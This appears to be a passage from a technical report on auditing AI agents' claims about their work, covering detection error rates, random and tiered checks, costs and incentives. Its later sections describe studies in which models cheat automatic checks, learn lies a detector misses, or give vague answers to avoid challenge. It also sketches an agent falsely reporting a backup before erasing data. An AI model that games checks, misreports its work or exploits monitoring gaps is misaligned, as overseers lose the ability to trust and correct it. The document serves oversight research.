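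As in the face trials, the value of $a$ depends on the kind of deception. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2021), in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers*, write the payoff from a type of biometric attack $i$ as

$$u_i=r(1-p_i)-c_f\,p_i-c_i$$

where $r$ is the reward for success, $p_i$ the chance of detection, $c_f$ the cost of failure and $c_i$ the cost of the attack. If all attacks cost about the same, a rational attacker chooses the one with the lowest $p_i$. The 3.3% is already a worst-case rate, but only for attacks that the testers tried. An agent that had learned which false claims survive a rerun, such as the best result of many runs, would face a weaker check. If half of its false claims passed, 60% would escape in total.

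### What a failed challenge means

The chance that a failed claim is really false depends on how common false claims are. If a share $\pi$ of the challenged claims are false, and a share $b$ of true claims fail, then the share of failures that are false is

$$\frac{\pi(1-a)}{\pi(1-a)+(1-\pi)\,b}$$

The table applies the borrowed error rates to two cases in which the overseer challenges everything. The first uses the share of false reports that Yang and colleagues found. The second assumes that one claim in a thousand is deceptive and the rest are true.

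| | Common false reports | Rare deception |
|---|---|---|
| Number challenged | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| False | 372 | 10 |
| False and caught | 360 | about 10 |
| False and missed | 12 | fewer than 1 |
| True but failed | 30 | about 480 |
| Share of failures that are false | 92% | 2% |

Failing the same challenge is strong evidence in the first case but weak evidence in the second. An overseer who shut down every agent that failed would be right nine times in ten in the first case, but only one time in 50 in the second.

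Rare deception would be even harder to identify in practice, because many of the other claims would be false by mistake. If one in five were, which is roughly the rate among the claims in Yang and colleagues' data, about 2,300 of the 10,000 claims would fail the challenge, and only ten of those would be deceptive. Most of the 2,300 would be false, but the challenge would not show which ten were deliberate.

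A second challenge can remove some of the false alarms. If its errors were independent of the first, 23 of the 480 true claims that failed would fail again, as would nine of the ten deceptive ones, so 29% of the remaining failures would be deceptive claims. But a program that needs unusual hardware will fail again on the same machine, so the second challenge should differ from the first, for example by comparing the claim with a protected log.

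### Random checks

Suppose an overseer challenges 10% of claims at random. A single false claim then has about a 10% chance of being caught (9.7% with the borrowed miss rate). For an agent that makes $N$ false claims, and an overseer who challenges a share $q$ of all claims, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-\bigl(1-q(1-a)\bigr)^N$$

With $q=0.1$ and 20 false claims, this is 87%. Seven false claims are enough to make a catch more likely than not.

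Random checks suit agents that misreport repeatedly. If an agent makes 20 false claims and the overseer checks one claim in ten at random, the checks will catch only two of the false claims on average, but the overseer will then know that something is wrong and can go back through the saved records to challenge the rest. Random checks rarely catch a single grave act. An agent that falsely reports once that it backed up a database before erasing it will escape nine times in ten, so the overseer has to check every act of that kind before it happens.

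The same arithmetic applies to a fault that persists from one inspection to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects eight of a company's 20 controls each year and recognises a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a particular deficiency is 32% in one year and 68.6% over three.

That calculation assumes that the auditor has an independent 80% chance of recognising a deficiency at each inspection. If the auditor instead always recognises 80% of deficiencies and never recognises the other 20%, the first-year figure is still 32%, but the three-year figure falls to 63%, and the figure never exceeds 80% over any number of years.

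### Repeated challenges and clean records

A missed-deception rate of 3.3% also leaves unclear how much a second challenge would help. Only about one false claim in 900 would pass both challenges if their errors were independent, but the second would catch nothing new if the same 3.3% of false claims always pass. With independent errors, an overseer who rejects a claim after any failure would also reject 9.4% of true claims over two challenges.

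Taking a majority vote among repeated calls to an AI judge does not solve the problem, because the vote exaggerates whatever tendency the judge has on a given kind of case (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*). With three independent calls, the vote raises accuracy from 80% to about 90% where the judge is usually right, but lowers it from 40% to about 35% where the judge is usually wrong.

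A long record without failures leaves room for some false claims, just as 207 detected masks in NIST's trial left room for a miss rate of 1.4%. After $n$ random challenges without a failure, the largest failure rate $f$ that would still give a 5% chance of such a record is

$$f=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean challenges, up to 1% of claims could still be false, at 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact requirement as 299 trials. An overseer who accepts a lower standard needs fewer. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), about 45 clean trials are enough to put a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one claim in a thousand is deceptive, an overseer would need about 3,000.

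The $3/n$ bound covers only false claims that the challenge can expose. If half of all false claims would pass the challenge, the bound on false claims doubles to $6/n$. The trials also have to be approximately independent, and 300 reruns of the same test are not. With a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, about 14 of 300 true claims would fail the challenge, so the overseer has to investigate the failures and count only those that don't turn out to be false alarms.

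Kaur shows that clean results provide the least evidence about the rarest harms. If an evaluator wants to know whether a model misbehaves on 0.1% of prompts or 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. By contrast, if a testing campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, a single campaign that finds nothing divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. For an overseer of agents, this favours a few challenges aimed at a specific suspected fault over many routine ones.

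### Replacing the borrowed rates

Random checks have another use, which is to measure how common false claims are. Suppose an AI judge accepts 800 of 1,000 reports, and the overseer picks 100 of the 1,000 at random for a thorough check. Among these, the judge has wrongly accepted 12 and wrongly rejected three. Each checked report stands for ten, so the estimated number of sound reports is

$$800-10\times12+10\times3=710$$

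with a margin of error of about 70. The estimate does not depend on the judge being accurate. A poor judge only widens the margin, as long as the overseer picks the reports at random with known probabilities.

Ameur and colleagues tested a more refined version of this method on four partly simulated agents. They compared it with correcting all four agents' scores using the same pair of error rates for the judge. This correction was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts, while random audits kept the largest average error below 0.3 points. In a harder test, auditing 12% of the agents' runs kept the typical error at about two points.

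Error rates from face checks are not a reliable guide to reruns, because a judge's accuracy depends on what it is judging. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three AI judges recognised 84–88% of successes among the shortest runs but only 18–48% among the longest. If a judge's error rates do not carry over from one agent to another, they are even less likely to carry over from face checks to reruns.

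Overseers should also decide in advance when to stop checking. In 200 simulations, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every run. The interval contained the true value every time in only 53.5% of the simulations, so anyone who stopped as soon as the results looked good would often have been misled. A wider interval designed for continuous monitoring contained the true value every time in 99.5% of the simulations.

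### What the challenges cost

A challenge to an agent has no standard price, unlike a 23-second face check. If each chip costs $3 an hour, repeating a 24-hour training run on eight chips costs $576, and five repeats cost $2,880. Using one chip for ten minutes to load the saved model and score it again costs 50 cents.

Designing a check can take more work than running it. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, needs a full agent session with repeated builds and test runs to audit one piece of work from scratch, but replaying an existing test on another piece takes a single execution. It therefore shares every new test across all attempts at the same task. An overseer of many similar agents could do the same, but the agents could predict a shared test once they had seen it.

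When an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, the number of repeats matters too. *AgentAssay* (2026) estimates that 15–25 trials are enough for agents that behave consistently, compared with about 100 under a fixed rule that assumes the worst case. For lie detection, however, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that more queries and larger probes helped only modestly, while access to the model's internal activations mattered more.

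The table compares four policies for 1,000 claims. All of the inputs are assumptions:

- 200 claims are false. Fifty claims are high-stakes, and ten of those are false.
- The trigger flags 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones.
- A challenge passes 3.3% of false claims and fails 4.8% of true ones.
- A challenge costs $10 in computing, and a person spends half an hour, at $60 an hour, reviewing each failure.

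The tiered policy challenges all high-stakes claims, every flagged claim among the rest, and a random 10% of what remains.

| Policy | Challenges | False claims caught | False claims missed | High-stakes ones missed | True claims failed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge all | 1,000 | 193 | 7 | 0.3 | 38 | $16,950 |
| On suspicion | 200 | 155 | 45 | 2.3 | 2 | $6,700 |
| Random 10% | 100 | 19 | 181 | 9.0 | 4 | $1,700 |
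| Tiered | 316 | 160 | 40 | 0.3 | 7 | $8,190 |

The tiered policy catches as many high-stakes false claims as challenging every claim would, for about half the cost. Challenging every claim would catch another 33 ordinary false claims at about $265 each, which is worthwhile only if missing one costs more than that. It might, since a missed false claim can waste hours of later work.

Random checking looks poor in this comparison because the table leaves out what random checks reveal about unflagged claims. In the tiered policy, for example, they could show that the trigger had stopped working.

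The ranking by cost stays the same, but the totals depend heavily on the price of a rerun. If each challenge cost $576, challenging everything would cost about $583,000 and the tiered policy $187,000. At that price, an overseer would want to try cheap checks first. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tested this approach on 32 records of coding agents' work, and 18 of the records never reached the last stage, a vote among five AI reviews. That result doesn't account for the cost of generating the tests.

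The table leaves out delay and the loss of honest work. Work that depends on a claim has to wait if the challenge comes first, though the tiered policy could hold up only the 50 high-stakes claims and check the others afterwards. The table's figures are also based on the assumption that a person reviews each failure and accepts the true claims. Rejecting failures automatically would save the reviewer's time but discard 38 sound pieces of work under the first policy and seven under the last.

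### Whether the risk of detection changes behaviour

These estimates treat the number of false claims as fixed, but inspections in human institutions are also meant to deter them. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector can't check everything and the person being inspected knows it. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the example of a US income programme that pays only people with less than $2,000 in assets. A false application is worth the payment, minus the chance of an audit times the penalty, so lying stops being profitable once that chance is high enough.

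For an agent, let $R_u$ be the reward for a false claim that escapes, $R_h$ the reward for an honest report and $R_c$ the reward, usually negative, for a false claim that the overseer catches. Honesty pays better when the chance of detection satisfies

$$q(1-a)>\frac{R_u-R_h}{R_u-R_c}$$

If the three rewards are 10, 6 and −10, the overseer has to catch more than 20% of false claims. With the borrowed miss rate, it has to challenge at least 21% of them to do that.

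A larger penalty lowers the required audit rate, and Das and colleagues prove that in their model it never hurts the overseer. But in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), Agarwal, Lin and colleagues argue that once heavy penalties have made an agent mostly honest, an auditor finds little and, if each check takes resources, has a reason to stop looking. The results differ because Das and colleagues assume that the overseer commits to an audit rate in advance. This is a good argument for fixing the rate and not lowering it after a month in which checks find little. Heavier penalties also fall on honest agents whenever a true claim fails a check. The agent also has to know about the checks. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) notes that when audits are hidden, agents respond to the audit rate they believe in, which may be lower than the real one.

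Probably none of this applies to a language model in the way it applies to a person. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed between updates, so being caught does not by itself teach it anything, though it can change the model's behaviour if the developer uses the results in training. A warning in the agent's instructions might also have some effect, but these studies did not test one. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

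*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests audits during training. The models were trained with automatic checks that they could cheat, for example by writing their own test function for a programming problem. A stronger check then audited some of the answers that had passed, and the training penalised any cheating it found. In the programming task, a passing answer scored 3.5, an honest failure 0.5 and a caught cheat usually −2.5. With these scores, the formula predicts that audits must catch half of the cheats to deter cheating. The table compares that prediction with the results for this task and a number puzzle.

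| Audits and penalty | Catch rate needed | Share audited | Cheating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, random, −2.5 | 50% | 33% | 36–56% of answers |
| Programming, random groups, −11.5 | 20% | 40% | Continued in both runs |
| Puzzle, random, −5.94 | 14% | 28% | Below 1% |
| Programming, targeted, −2.5 | 50% | 33% | Near zero |

The formula is right about the first and third rows and wrong about the other two, because the effect of the audits depended on which answers they checked as well as how many. The training method has the model write a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it reinforces a cheating answer most strongly when few others in the group pass. The targeted audits started with the groups that had the fewest passing answers and eliminated nearly all cheating. Random audits used about twice as many checks and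 left cheating close to the 53% seen without any audits.

In the puzzle task, models trained with the large penalty stopped cheating but scored 6–12 percentage points lower on new problems than models trained with targeted audits. All of these models were small, with three or four billion parameters, and were trained under audit for only 40 steps.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, got good results from random audits. They adjusted each training step to move the model away from the cheats that the audits had found, instead of deducting a reward. The model had to replace digits according to a rule, and the automatic check covered only the last two digits. After ordinary training, 99.4% of answers passed the check but only 2.2% were correct. With a random quarter of the accepted answers audited, 95.2% were correct, close to the 97.2% with all of them audited.

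Training can also teach a model to avoid detection. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, gave a reward of 2 for a lie that a detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it caught. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the trained models lied in more than 85% of their answers, even though by the formula lying should have no advantage once the detector catches a third of lies. The formula assumes a fixed chance of detection, but a model that tries many answers during training can find the kinds of lie that the detector misses. Such a model acts like Khodabakhsh and Akhtar's rational attacker, but it doesn't need to plan, because training selects the lies that work.

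The same training produced mostly honest models when the detector was sensitive enough. A method that learns from a fixed set of example answers, which gives the model less opportunity to explore, also produced mostly honest models, and its models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detector settings.

A third possibility is that the model learns to say less. Agarwal and colleagues trained one model to write code and another to audit it, and adjusted the rewards as the two adapted. Wrong answers fell from 62% to 29% of the total. But on a separate set of programming problems, the trained model declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems overall than a model trained with a simple fixed reward. In a variant that had no auditor and rewarded declining, the model declined to answer almost everything. An agent under similar pressure might write reports too vague to challenge,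 which would make its missed-deception rate misleadingly low.

An overseer who uses challenge results in training should hold some challenges out, as Cundy and Gleave recommend for lie detectors. If the agent starts failing less often on the challenges used in training but not on the others, it has probably learned to pass the training challenges rather than to report honestly.
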